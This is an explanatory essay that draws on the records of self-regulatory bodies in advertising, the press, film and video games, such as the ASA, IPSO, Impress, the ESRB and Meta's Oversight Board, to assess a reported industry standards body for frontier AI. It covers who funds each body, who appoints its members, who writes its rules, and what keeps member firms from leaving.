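# What industry self-regulatory councils in media and advertising suggest about frontier AI oversight

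## What a self-regulatory council is and why AI is compared with one

A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry sets up and funds to write rules for its own firms and judge breaches of them. British advertisers have had one since 1962 and American advertisers since 1971. Hollywood studios, British newspapers and video-game publishers also have their own. These bodies go by names such as council, board, authority or commission, and the name is a poor guide to a body's powers.

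In 2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, took up the idea. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Critics objected before the plan had a name. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". It also reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian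 AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel".

SAFA has no record to examine, but the older bodies have records going back decades. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, point out that film, broadcasting and video games were young industries with fairly few competitors when they began to police themselves, and that the firms probably understood the new technology better than legislators did. Governments were also threatening to step in. All of that holds for frontier AI now. The comparison is weakest on the stakes. Advertisements are public, and a regulator can have one withdrawn before it does much more damage, but an AI model can do harm that nobody outside the company sees or that no later ruling can undo.

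### From voluntary code to supervised body

Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), from the UK's communications regulator, arranges the options by how much the state is involved. At one end is no regulation, where firms follow the market and whatever good practice they choose. Next comes self-regulation, in which an industry collectively runs a scheme without formal government oversight. General law still binds the firms, but usually no public authority can step in to enforce the scheme's own rules. In co-regulation, an industry body applies the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. At the other end is statutory regulation, where the state makes and enforces the rules.

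The most important term for telling these apart is "public backstop", meaning a court or agency that can act when the industry body fails or a firm ignores it.

The Leveson Inquiry, which examined the British press after a phone-hacking scandal, used the same four steps and noted that the scale could be divided almost as finely as one liked. A voluntary code with nobody to judge breaches belongs near the bottom. American radio broadcasters adopted one in 1928 but had no way to enforce it, and according to Cusumano and colleagues, it was soon largely forgotten.

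A single organisation can also fall at two points on the scale. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) regulates posters, print and online advertising under a code that the industry writes and no agency has to approve. It can refer advertisers who keep breaking the rules and will not co-operate to Trading Standards, the local-government service that enforces consumer law. This is only a partial backstop, because Trading Standards does not enforce the ASA's code. For television and radio, Ofcom handed the daily work of regulating advertising to the ASA in 2004 but kept overall legal responsibility. According to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, Ofcom signs off major changes to the broadcast code, checks the ASA against performance indicators, and can take action against broadcasters whom the ASA refers to it.

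By these definitions FINRA is a co-regulator, although it is usually called a self-regulatory organisation, because the SEC supervises it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats it as a hybrid of private and public, alongside NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the US electrical grid. The proposal that started the present round also included government supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Hassabis asked for a "federally overseen" body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the federal version stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. SAFA as reported therefore resembles FINRA but has no supervisor equivalent to the SEC, which puts it a full step below FINRA on the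 scale.

That step may leave it without some tools. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are running, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four institutional settings. It classes three technical checks as blocked altogether in that setting, because each depends on a trusted outsider to certify the result. The study's definition of self-regulation excludes industry consortia that accredit laboratories or independent auditors, which could do better, according to the study. SAFA might qualify for that exception, since Stan reports that it would set standards for certifying outside auditors.

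Cusumano and colleagues also use "self-regulation" for a single firm that imposes rules on itself. A developer's own safety policy is self-regulation in that wide sense, but it involves no self-regulatory body, because the company alone writes it, applies it and can change it.

### The bodies in advertising, the press, film and games

In the UK, Parliament controlled television commercials from the start of commercial broadcasting in 1955, but print and poster advertising had no formal regulator. In 1961 advertisers, agencies and media owners formed the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) to write a code for non-broadcast advertising, and in 1962 CAP set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to apply it. At the time, a government inquiry, the Molony Committee, was considering whether Britain needed an American-style statutory regulator for advertising. The ASA judges whether advertisements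 mislead, harm or offend.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for US advertising, dates from 1971 and followed years of public complaint about deceptive advertising. It decides whether advertisers can support their claims, usually after a competitor challenges them, and an advertiser that loses can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. In one dispute, the leading maker of robot vacuums challenged rivals' claims that their machines reduced asthma or that ultraviolet lamps on the underside sterilised the floor. The lamps never stayed over one spot long enough to kill anything. The claims came off the market, according to MediaPost's *Independent Industry Self-Regulation Can Work in Big Tech, Too*, a commentary that supports the system and uses a favourable example.

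**The British press.** Newspapers founded the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government-appointed committee on privacy offered them a last chance to regulate themselves before legislation. It ruled on complaints under a code that editors wrote. The PCC closed in 2014, after the discovery that reporters had been listening to private voicemails discredited it. Most large publishers then set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which judges complaints under the same editors' code but, unlike the PCC, can impose fines. IPSO chose not to seek recognition under the system that the Leveson Inquiry led to, in which an outside panel certifies that a regulator meets set criteria for independence and effectiveness. Impress, whose members are mostly small and independent publishers, obtained recognition in 2016.

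**Film.** The Hollywood studios' trade association, now the Motion Picture Association, adopted age ratings in 1968, replacing an older code on what films could show. Court rulings had undone state censorship, and public concern had shifted to what children were watching. A panel of paid parents rates each film. The scale now runs from G, for general audiences, to NC-17, which bars anyone aged 17 or under.

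The video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 in response to a 1993 US Senate hearing on violent games. Senator Joseph Lieberman had introduced a bill for a government ratings commission and told the industry he would push it through unless companies acted first. Publishers send the ESRB footage of a game's most graphic content, and it assigns an age rating. Almost all games sold in the United States and Canada now carry one.

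The ratings boards review products before release, while the press bodies and, outside broadcasting, the advertising bodies mostly act on complaints after publication. Hassabis's scheme, under which developers would hand over models up to 30 days before launch, is in this respect much closer to the ESRB than to the ASA.

### One complaint at the ASA

For example, a small company might claim on its website that its posture belt is clinically proven to end back pain within two weeks. CAP's code already requires advertisers to hold evidence for factual claims before publishing them. A small levy on advertising spending pays for the whole system.

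A customer whose back still hurts can complain through a free form on the ASA's website, and one complaint is enough. The ASA also monitors advertising itself. When a complaint arrives, staff first check that the advertisement falls within their remit. In 2007 company websites were outside the rules, and the ASA says it had to reject almost two in three complaints about online advertising for that reason. CAP announced in 2010 that it would extend the rules to company websites.

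If the problem is minor and the company agrees to change the wording, the case can end there. A medical claim is more likely to lead to a formal investigation. The ASA writes to the company asking for its proof, and the company sends a survey of satisfied customers. ASA staff, with an outside expert if they need one, conclude that a survey can't take the place of a clinical trial, and they draft a recommendation that both sides can comment on. The ASA's Council then decides. In this example, it upholds the complaint and publishes a ruling that names the company and tells it not to run the advertisement again in that form. Either side can ask an independent reviewer to look at the decision.

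The company pays no fine. Most advertisers comply at this point. If this one refuses, the ASA can ask media owners and online platforms to stop carrying its advertising. These businesses are gatekeepers because they can refuse service to a firm that breaks the rules. The ASA can then refer the company to Trading Standards, though it describes this as rarely necessary. Consumer law treats the ASA as the "established means" of dealing with misleading advertising, so in practice the authorities let it try first. If the company had made the same claim on television, a broadcaster that kept showing the advertisement would be answerable to Ofcom.

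### Constraining firms and legitimising them

A body *constrains* if it leads firms to do things they otherwise would not, and *legitimises* if it mainly lowers the pressure for other controls, such as a statute or a public regulator. The same body can do both. The following sections apply this test to each body.

Self-regulation of cigarette advertising in the 1960s served almost entirely to make the industry look legitimate. The Tobacco Institute, the American manufacturers' trade body, suggested several limits, including that its members not sponsor programmes aimed at young people, and all the major firms adopted them. Cusumano and colleagues report that the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. Congress eventually banned cigarette advertisements from the air, and they disappeared from television in 1971.

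Hollywood went through both phases. The studios founded their association in 1922 largely to head off censorship by cities and states, and for years producers dismissed its guidelines as bad for business. The association adopted a stricter code in 1930 but enforced it loosely. Then a Catholic organisation, the Legion of Decency, threatened boycotts, and the association began to levy fines of $25,000. This outside pressure turned a reassuring document into a binding one. Between 1934 and 1940 the number of films that needed cuts or bans fell by 70%, by the count of New York's censors. The studios had changed what they made, whether or not that was good for cinema.

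In Britain, the Molony Committee decided against a statutory advertising regulator because the industry now had its own scheme, though it warned that its conclusion depended on "the satisfactory working of the new scheme". The ASA still lists making further laws unnecessary among the reasons for the industry's code. The law firm Lewis Silkin, reporting a 2026 panel discussion that included the ASA's chief executive, called this the "old role" of self-regulation and argued that speed and expertise now matter more. The ASA does still constrain advertisers, and the posture-belt company has to take its claim down. AI companies face a similar suspicion that they use self-regulation to avoid laws. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Ben Wagner's warning against "ethics washing", in which companies turn to ethics as a soft alternative to regulation.

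Capture is a different failing, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees more than the public. It can happen to a government agency as easily as to an industry body. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of capture, on the ground that it favours the brokerages that fund it (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). A captured body will usually legitimise the firms it oversees, but an honest, weak one can do so too.

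The hard part of the test is the phrase "would not otherwise have done". Ofcom found that self-regulation works best where the industry's interests match the public's, and poorly where individual companies gain by staying out or breaking the code. Taken alone, that could mean that self-regulation succeeds only where firms would have behaved well anyway. But Ian Maitland, whose work Cusumano and colleagues draw on, argues that each firm fears losing business if it holds itself to a stricter standard than its rivals, so all of them do less than they would be willing to do together. Advertisers as a group profit from public trust, for example, while each one might profit from a misleading claim. A body that holds every firm to the same rule can therefore change behaviour without working against the industry's collective interest.

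AI developers describe themselves as being in this position. Hassabis writes of an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in September that he wanted the industry to co-ordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". If they mean it, a common rule could get each company to take precautions it would skip alone, and an industry body might achieve this among its members without state backing. That is much less likely where all the members gain from a release and the public bears the risk. The Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013) reprints Ofcom's advice to the Leveson Inquiry on such conflicts. Ofcom said that co-regulation handles them somewhat better than self-regulation because the backstop forces participants to find a solution, but that statutory regulation is usually the most effective model where commercial and public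 interests clearly diverge.

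## Who pays, who appoints and who writes the rules

A self-regulatory body's independence depends on who controls at least three things: its money, its appointments and its rules, including the rules that set its own powers. Industry bodies tend to claim independence as if it were a single property, but a body can be independent in one of these respects but not another. The ASA does not know which advertisers pay for it, but the industry writes the code it applies. IPSO's board has a lay majority, yet IPSO cannot change its own regulations without the publishers' consent.

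### Money

The agencies that buy advertising space collect the ASA's levy. If a furniture chain spends £1,000 on posters, the agency that books the space adds 0.1%, or £1, to the invoice. Every quarter the agency passes the money to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof), a separate company that raises the ASA's funds. A sister company, Basbof, receives the levy on television and radio advertising. Royal Mail also collects a 0.2% levy on certain bulk-mail contracts. Asbof and Basbof fund the ASA, and according to the ASA's *Our funding*, none of the three knows which advertisers have paid.

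ASA staff don't know which advertisers are good payers, so they cannot treat them more leniently. The levy is voluntary, and Royal Mail's *ASBOF has changed address* (2020) sets out how bulk mailers can claim refunds. An advertiser that pays nothing still has to follow the code and faces rulings. An advertiser angry about a ruling could stop paying, but the loss would be tiny and the ASA would not know who had stopped. The drawback is that nobody can pursue advertisers that don't pay.

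In 2025 the ASA took in £12.57 million, 11% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Financial Report*. Asbof and Basbof supplied £11.12 million of that. Digital platforms supplied £1.03 million through the European Advertising Standards Alliance, an association of national advertising bodies, and the rest came mostly from consultancy and training. The ASA spent £12.71 million and made a small loss for the third year running.

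The levy relies on agencies, so it misses a growing share of advertising. A business that buys search advertisements directly from Google may never use an agency, and online advertising now makes up about 75% of UK advertising spending. Platforms have therefore begun to pay directly. Google has paid through the European alliance since 2020, and Meta and TikTok have made yearly contributions to Asbof since 2021. The £1.03 million understates what platforms pay, because the accounts include the Asbof contributions in the levy total. Even with those contributions included, the levy's share of income fell from 94% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

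Asbof set up a taskforce in 2026 to design a new funding model, and Google and Meta have given extra money in the meantime, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. The ASA knows who gave this money, but not who pays the levy. It is also developing principles meant to make platforms more accountable for the advertising they carry, so some of its best-known funders are companies that it has started to oversee. That does not mean the money buys influence, but the ASA can no longer answer every suspicion by saying it doesn't know who paid. A levy keeps its payers anonymous only when there are many of them, so an AI body with three founding companies could not get the same anonymity from one.

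NAD, the American advertising body, charges its users instead. A company that challenges a competitor's claim pays a filing fee that rises with its revenue, and the side that appeals pays another fee. This gives NAD a reason to be quick and credible, since challengers who lost faith in it could go to court. It also skews the caseload towards claims that reduce a competitor's sales. No company has an obvious reason to pay to challenge a misleading claim that hurts only the people who buy the product, though NAD can open a case itself.

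The publishers that IPSO regulates fund it through the Regulatory Funding Company, which charges each publisher a fee based on readership and turnover. The arrangement resembles Asbof's, but the payers are few and publicly known. They also run the company, with votes in proportion to what they pay, so the largest newspaper groups have the most say.

Leveson wanted the industry and the regulator's board to agree funding four or five years at a time, well in advance, so that publishers could not punish an unwelcome decision at the next budget. IPSO got a five-year budget, running to the end of 2024, but this offers limited protection because nothing in the company's constitution requires it. In 2016 IPSO's first outside reviewer, the former civil servant Sir Joseph Pilling, recommended that the parties write the five-year term into the articles of association. According to the Transparency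 Project, a legal education charity, the second reviewer, Sir Bill Jeffrey, found some years later that they still had not. *IPSO flounders after damning report exposes its impotence*, by Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, adds that the two sides revisit the budget every year. IPSO replies that the yearly review only checks whether the original assumptions still hold.

### Appointments

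Lay members outnumber industry members on all the main British panels, though not by the same margin.

| Panel | Lay members | Industry members | Who picks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA Council | 8 | 4 | The ASA's chair, with the Council's ratification |
| IPSO board | 7 | 5 | IPSO's Appointment Panel |
| IPSO Complaints Committee | 7 | 5 | IPSO's board |
| IPSO Appointment Panel, when choosing the first chair | 3 | 2 | A selection body that the industry chose, by Hacked Off's account |

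The ASA figures come from a candidate pack (ASA, 2025) and exclude the chair, who is also independent. The IPSO figures date from its foundation in 2014, when *IPSO board revealed including former Sun ombudsman Bill Newman* (Ponsford, 2014) described the first board. The journalists on the Complaints Committee could not be serving editors. More recently, InPublishing reported that the board still had 12 members, with a lay majority, and that board members take no part in judging complaints.

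The last column matters more than the two before it. The ASA's chair chooses the Council, which rules on complaints, after open advertisement and interviews. The industry's funding boards, Asbof and Basbof, choose the chair after consulting the culture ministry, Ofcom and the Advertising Association, as the ASA explained when Baroness Morgan got the job in 2024. Asbof also appoints the Independent Reviewer of rulings, whom the chairs of the ASA and the funding boards advise. Mark Lund was running the UK arm of McCann Worldgroup, an advertising group, when he became Asbof's chairman, according to the News Media Association's *Mark Lund Appointed New Asbof Chairman* (2018).

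In a 2015 House of Lords debate, a speaker argued that the ASA had all the defects Leveson found in the press system, because its funders controlled both appointments and standards. The speaker added that a majority of outsiders on the Council did not fix this (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th October 2015*, 2015).

The best reply is that Asbof has chosen chairs who have reputations outside advertising and not much to gain by pleasing advertisers. Saxton Bampfylde's *Appointment of Chair* (2024), the recruiter's brief for the post, says the chair must be "demonstrably independent" of the industry. Lord Currie, who held the post until 2024, had been the first chair of both Ofcom and the competition authority, and Morgan is a former cabinet minister. This is a real safeguard, but it depends partly on Asbof's habit of choosing such people.

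The Council's industry seats raise the same worry to a lesser degree. Mark Howe, one of the four industry members, spent 17 years at Google, sat on Asbof's board, and was "instrumental" in arranging the deal under which Google helps fund the ASA. The ASA itself publishes these details. Howe is one of 12 Council members and serves in an individual capacity, under a conflict-of-interest policy.

At IPSO the industry's influence on appointments begins earlier, with its seats on the Appointment Panel. The panel has three members from outside publishing, one serving editor and one other person with a publishing background, and IPSO's chair joins them except when they are choosing a chair, according to InPublishing's *IPSO announces Appointments Panel*. The panel that chose the first chair, the former appeal judge Sir Alan Moses, therefore had three independent members and two from the industry.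 Leveson had asked for a "substantial majority" of members independent of the press. Hacked Off's *IPSO is clearly not independent* (2015), evidence to a parliamentary committee, adds that the panel worked by consensus, so either industry member could block a candidate. Under IPSO's articles at the time, the funding company also had to agree to the five industry members of the board, and it set the pay of the board, the Complaints Committee and the panel's independent members. Hacked Off is a party to this dispute, but most of the points it lists cite numbered clauses of IPSO's own documents.

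Hollywood's ratings board has fewer insiders than any of these. None of the parents who rate films may have another job in the film industry. But the studios' association chooses who runs the board, and a producer who dislikes a rating can appeal to a separate panel, which is drawn largely from studios, distributors and cinema chains and can make the final decision.

### Rules

CAP is supposed to write the ASA's code and leave the Council to judge whether advertisements break it, but in December 2026 the High Court found that CAP had been doing both. Young (2026), in *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules*, reports that CAP had itself decided that advertisements broke its rules and got Facebook to remove them. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on free expression only where the law provides for them, and Mrs Justice Ellenbogen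 held that CAP's claimed powers failed that test.

Tax Returned Ltd, which helps employees reclaim overpaid tax, brought the case. The company says Meta rejected its most successful advertisement in February 2024, at the start of the company's busiest season, and that it later learned CAP had reported the advertisement while presenting itself as the ASA. CAP gave no warning and no chance to reply. The company also says CAP conceded during the case that the advertisement had never broken the code. The judge warned that, if CAP's argument were accepted, writing, interpreting, applying and enforcing the rules would "become concentrated within a single industry body".

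This company's case never reached the ASA's lay majority or its Independent Reviewer, so neither could protect it. A careful appointments process protects people only when the appointees make the decision.

IPSO has the opposite problem. Its Complaints Committee decides the complaints, but publishers control the rules it applies. The committee that writes the Editors' Code belongs to the Regulatory Funding Company, which sets the committee's budget and its balance of industry and lay members, and can veto changes to the code. The Transparency Project lists these powers in its account of a 2019 study by the Media Standards Trust, a charity that had earlier founded Hacked Off. Leveson recommended making the regulator's board responsible for the code, with editors advising. Under the 2015 rules, the funding company could also veto IPSO's regulations and wrote the guidance on the size of fines.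 IPSO has changed its rules, but with the publishers' agreement. In IPSO's *Press regulator announces changes to its rules and regulations*, its chief executive stressed "extensive consultation with publishers" when introducing one set of amendments.

Whoever writes the regulations can narrow a regulator's powers by changing one word. Leveson recommended that a press regulator should be able to fine a publisher for "serious or systemic" breaches of the code. IPSO's regulations have "serious and systemic" instead. Read literally, that rules out a fine for one very grave breach by a normally careful newspaper, or for a long run of minor breaches. Ramsay and Barnett, two media academics who studied IPSO's origins, found that industry representatives put the wording in at the last minute.

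IPSO replied that there is no significant difference, since both phrases imply serious wrongdoing. It also pointed out that it can open a standards investigation on four other grounds, such as a publisher's failure to do what the board requires, and that it must complete such an investigation before it can fine anyone. Hacked Off answered that only the first ground can lead to a fine, and asked why nobody changes the wording back if it makes no difference, which seems a fair question. IPSO's critics and its second reviewer agree that no standards investigation had taken place by the time Jeffrey reported.

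### Scoring IPSO against Leveson

Publishers gave the Leveson Inquiry their own plan for a new regulator in July 2012, months before the inquiry reported. Leveson rejected it, concluding that it "fails to offer genuine independence from the industry". Ramsay and Barnett (2021), in *IPSO*, divided the plan into 84 components and looked for each one in IPSO's governing documents. They found about three-quarters of them, with some passages copied word for word. In a few places the publishers had weakened the plan.

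This is good evidence about where IPSO's rules came from but weaker evidence about how IPSO behaves. Ramsay and Barnett accept that its staff may be diligent, but argue that the governing documents limit what staff can do.

The Media Standards Trust used the same documents but started from 38 of Leveson's recommendations and checked how many IPSO met. In 2013, before IPSO had opened, the trust found that it met 12 and failed 20, and could not tell about the other six. In 2019, after five years of operation, IPSO met 13 and failed 25. It now met two recommendations it had failed in 2013 and failed one it had met, and all six unclear cases had turned out to be failures.

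Pilling, whom IPSO had commissioned, reached a very different count in 2016, with 32 met and six failed. The gap comes partly from method. The Media Standards Trust worked from the documents and, IPSO complained, never approached IPSO for information. IPSO said its own reviewer's report was more accurate because he had full access and also heard from critics. The trust objected that he had relied largely on interviews with people from IPSO and news organisations, and seemed not to have considered the funding company's role at all. Hacked Off added that he had not spoken to anyone who had complained to IPSO.

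Both complaints have some force. A review based on documents can miss good practice, and one that leaves out the funding company omits most of what is in dispute. Neither total deserves much weight, because a count treats a recommendation that a regulator *consider* encouraging newspapers to link to their sources as equal to one about who appoints the board.

Jeffrey's review is more useful here because he was sympathetic to IPSO. He thought it well managed, found its complaints process fair, and saw no decision that struck him as unreasonable. He said it followed Leveson in most significant respects apart from the recommendations on recognition. Yet he also concluded that the industry's "decisive say" over the scheme and the regulations, together with its ownership of the code, placed "significant constraints on IPSO's independence". A friendly reviewer and a hostile one therefore agree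 about the rules but disagree about how much publishers' control matters. Jeffrey's findings on fairness suggest that this control does little harm to how ordinary complaints are handled. It would do more harm where IPSO wanted a power that publishers did not want it to have.

### Recognition, and the trouble with Impress's money

Leveson expected disputes over whether a press regulator was independent. Given the history, he thought the public should not have to take the regulator's word for it, so he proposed a process called recognition, in which a separate body would check the regulator at the start and again at intervals. He wanted a statute to create that body, but newspapers objected to legislation about the press, and ministers instead used a Royal Charter, a formal instrument issued in the monarch's name. The resulting Press Recognition Panel has no links to the industry or the government,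 and ministers cannot alter the Charter without a supermajority in Parliament.

The Charter's criteria cover the same three controls. An independent panel must choose the chair and the board, most board members must be independent of the press, and no serving editor may sit on the board. The industry and the board must agree on the funding, and the board must certify that it is adequate. The board must have the final say over the code. A regulator can meet these criteria even if the industry funds it and takes some part in appointments.

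Recognition certified Impress's independence, which its much larger rival, IPSO, could not claim, and offered its members a potential advantage in court. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. Governments never brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. The remaining benefit is mostly status, which Impress's chief executive, Ed Procter, invoked in an interview with Maher (2022), in *IPSO v Impress*, when he called his organisation "an approved public interest regulator" and IPSO a complaints handler.

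IPSO's supporters object to recognition because they think the press should not answer to any body the state has set up, and the News Media Association, the publishers' trade group, accused Impress of being "a state-sponsored regulator". This objection is weaker because the publishers proposed a Royal Charter of their own during the negotiations. IPSO also could not qualify for recognition while the funding company owns the code, so publishers would have to give up control of it before IPSO applied. David Wolfe, who chaired the recognition panel, thought the system had still pushed IPSO to improve, though IPSO remained "a long way short" of what the inquiry had in mind.

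Impress's own weak point is its funding. Its members' fees could not support it, and most of its money came through the Independent Press Regulation Trust from the family charity of Max Mosley, the former Formula 1 boss who campaigned against press intrusion. In 2017 the News Media Association argued that this dependence should have ruled out recognition. The High Court rejected the challenge that year, but the objection is reasonable. The Charter's drafters worried about influence from the industry and the government, and gave less thought to influence from a wealthy private donor with strong views about newspapers.

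There is little sign that Mosley's views shaped the rulings. The Skwawkbox, a left-wing news site, accounted for eight of the 13 breaches that Impress had recorded by 2022. Its editor, Steve Walker, called some of the rulings bizarre but thought Impress did its job diligently, regardless of who funded it. This evidence is limited because the national tabloids with most to fear from a Mosley-funded regulator never joined. The charity had guaranteed its funding only to the end of 2022. Procter said that year that Impress was gradually ending its reliance on the money and seeking more from subscriptions, other foundations and commercial services.

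### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Meta tried to protect the board's funding with an irrevocable trust, which pays the board's members and staff. The company put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision. The board's funding is therefore better protected than IPSO's, but if the trust spends its capital, Meta can decline to provide more.

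Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, then selected the other early members jointly with them. Since then, the board has chosen the candidates and the trustees have formally appointed them. Under the board's charter, the trustees can't dismiss a member over a content decision.

Meta writes the content standards that its Oversight Board applies, and the board's charter cannot change without Meta's agreement. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's policy recommendations are only advisory. The board can consider only a narrow part of what Meta does. For example, users can appeal to it over a deleted post, but it cannot order changes to the system that decides which posts people see.

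In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The charter did not require Meta to ask the board first. In April, in rulings on individual posts, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and recommended that the company assess their effects on human rights.

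## Who is bound, and what stops a company from leaving

Voluntary membership is a basic weakness in any regulator, because the companies most likely to lose its rulings have the most to gain from staying out. A careful newspaper, for example, gives up little by joining a press regulator because it will seldom lose a ruling. Members can also threaten to leave, and a regulator that fears losing a publisher may go easier on it. Advertising and video games have partly avoided the problem by relying on gatekeepers, which can refuse a product whether or not its maker has joined a regulatory body.

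### Leaving a press council

Richard Desmond's company Northern & Shell published the Daily Express, the Daily Star and OK! magazine. In January 2008, after a quarrel over fees with a newspaper trade association, it stopped paying the levy that funded the PCC, the press body that IPSO later replaced. It paid nothing for more than 13 months. During that time its newspapers paid £550,000 in libel damages to the parents of Madeleine McCann, a British child who had disappeared in Portugal, and apologised on their front pages. The PCC still ruled on complaints about the papers.

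The company later resumed payment, then refused again. This time the industry's funding body, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), excluded it. From January 2011 the PCC no longer handled complaints about the company's titles, according to PressBoF (2011). The penalty for leaving fell on the people the papers wrote about, who lost a free complaints service. The company saved its levy, which would have been nearly £200,000 for the earlier gap. The PCC cost about £2 million a year to run, according to The Independent, so it could manage without the levy, but it no longer covered a major national newspaper group.

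Publishers can leave a regulator because it is too weak to be worth belonging to, as well as because it is too strict with them. Desmond told the Leveson Inquiry that he had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. Leveson accepted that this might be partly self-serving but found it understandable. Lionel Barber, who edited the Financial Times, told the inquiry that the PCC had lost credibility in 2009 by criticising the Guardian's reporting on phone hacking.

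The second reason probably better explains why some national titles never joined IPSO. Maher lists the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Independent and the Evening Standard as having declined to join. Their conduct had not caused the inquiry, and the Guardian had exposed much of the phone hacking. IPSO still covered more than 95% of national newspapers by circulation, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Consultation on the Leveson Inquiry and Its Implementation* (2018). That figure slightly overstates IPSO's reach, since the Independent had stopped printing by then.

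Threats to leave are harder to count, but the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press* mentions two, by the Daily Mirror and the Financial Times, each after the PCC ruled against the paper. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011, said that only a small minority of editors reacted with such disdain, but accepted that the threats suggested the balance of power might be wrong.

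Publishers who leave a press council sometimes set up their own replacement. Seven West Media, which owned The West Australian newspaper, left the Australian Press Council in April 2012 and announced its own complaints body. Blight (2012), in *Seven West Media to start its own complaints body*, pointed out that the timing was awkward because a government-commissioned inquiry had called for stronger state control only weeks earlier. In 2016 the South African publisher Independent Media left its country's press council and appointed an ombudsman who had edited several of its newspapers, according to TimesLIVE's *Independent Media’s exit from Press Council ‘plays into hands of those in power’* (2016). Readers of both groups could still complain, but only to someone the publisher had chosen.

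### Contracts and notice periods

After Northern & Shell withdrew from press self-regulation, British publishers proposed to the Leveson Inquiry that each publisher sign a five-year contract. A publisher that tried to leave early would still have to pay the levy and co-operate until the contract ended.

Leveson thought this scheme was better than the PCC but saw several gaps. Publishers could all leave after five years or agree on something weaker. A publisher that sold a newspaper had only to make reasonable efforts to bring the buyer into the scheme. Above all, the contract bound publishers to each other, so enforcing it could mean one newspaper group suing another, and Leveson could not see why a group would bother.

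The Leveson Inquiry's *Analysis of the Model Proposed by the PCC and PressBoF* also found the plan's incentives to join weak. One idea was to give press cards only to journalists whose employers had signed up to an ethical code. The association that issues the cards voted on this in July 2012, but the proposal fell short of the required 75% majority. Leveson also objected that it came close to licensing journalists and could punish reporters for their newsroom's culture. Another idea was for the Press Association, the national news agency, to offer worse terms to publishers that stayed out, which raised doubts under competition law.

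After Seven West left, the Australian Press Council's remaining publishers made a stronger commitment. They agreed to give four years' notice before withdrawing, to keep paying throughout, and to make both duties legally binding. They also doubled the council's funding to A$1.6 million, according to the Australian Press Council's *Publishers Agree on Major Strengthening of the Press Council* (2012). A publisher angry about a ruling must therefore stay for four more years, by which time the anger may have passed. In June 2026, the council's list of publisher groups still included News Corp and Nine, which had absorbed Fairfax, but not Seven West (Australian Press Council, 2026). A long notice period can hold members who have already agreed to it, but it gives outsiders no reason to join.

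### Section 40

Parliament tried to supply that reason with section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. The section changed who would pay the lawyers when somebody sued a news publisher over its coverage. In English courts the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs as well as its own. Suppose a reader sues a newspaper for libel and each side spends £200,000. Leaving aside any damages, and assuming that the loser pays in full, the bill would have fallen like this:

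| Newspaper's position | Newspaper wins | Newspaper loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Reader pays £400,000 | Newspaper pays £400,000 |
| Member of a recognised regulator | Reader pays £400,000 | Each side pays £200,000 |
| Outside, but able to join one | Newspaper pays £400,000 | Newspaper pays £400,000 |

The rules on court costs were built around the requirement that a recognised regulator offer cheap arbitration. A newspaper that stayed outside had denied the reader a cheap alternative to court, so it would pay for the court case. A reader who sued a member newspaper had passed up arbitration, so they could not recover their costs from it. Judges could depart from these rules if arbitration could not have settled the dispute, or if another result was "just and equitable".

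Section 40 could not apply until a regulator had gained recognition and ministers had brought the section into force. Impress gained recognition in October 2016. A week later the government opened a consultation on whether to bring section 40 into force or repeal it.

National newspapers printed coupons for readers to cut out and send in. The Press Recognition Panel complains in its *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025) that they did so without properly explaining the issue. The government received 174,730 direct responses, with 79% in favour of repealing section 40 and 7% in favour of bringing it fully into force, but warned against treating these figures as representative of the public. Publishers also had a substantive argument about legal costs. One national editor wrote that their newspaper had won three libel cases in three years, in which lawyers earned more than £6.5 million,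 and that section 40 would have left the newspaper with the bill.

In March 2018 ministers announced that they would repeal the section without ever using it, partly because so few publishers had joined a recognised regulator that the rule could deter investigative journalism. This reasoning was circular, since the rule was meant to make publishers join. The rule's defenders also had a weak point, because 46% of respondents thought it would not persuade publishers to join, against 12% who thought it would. Many publishers vowed never to join Impress, but they had good reason to say so while ministers were still deciding. They could also have escaped the rule by getting their own regulator recognised, and nobody found out whether they would have.

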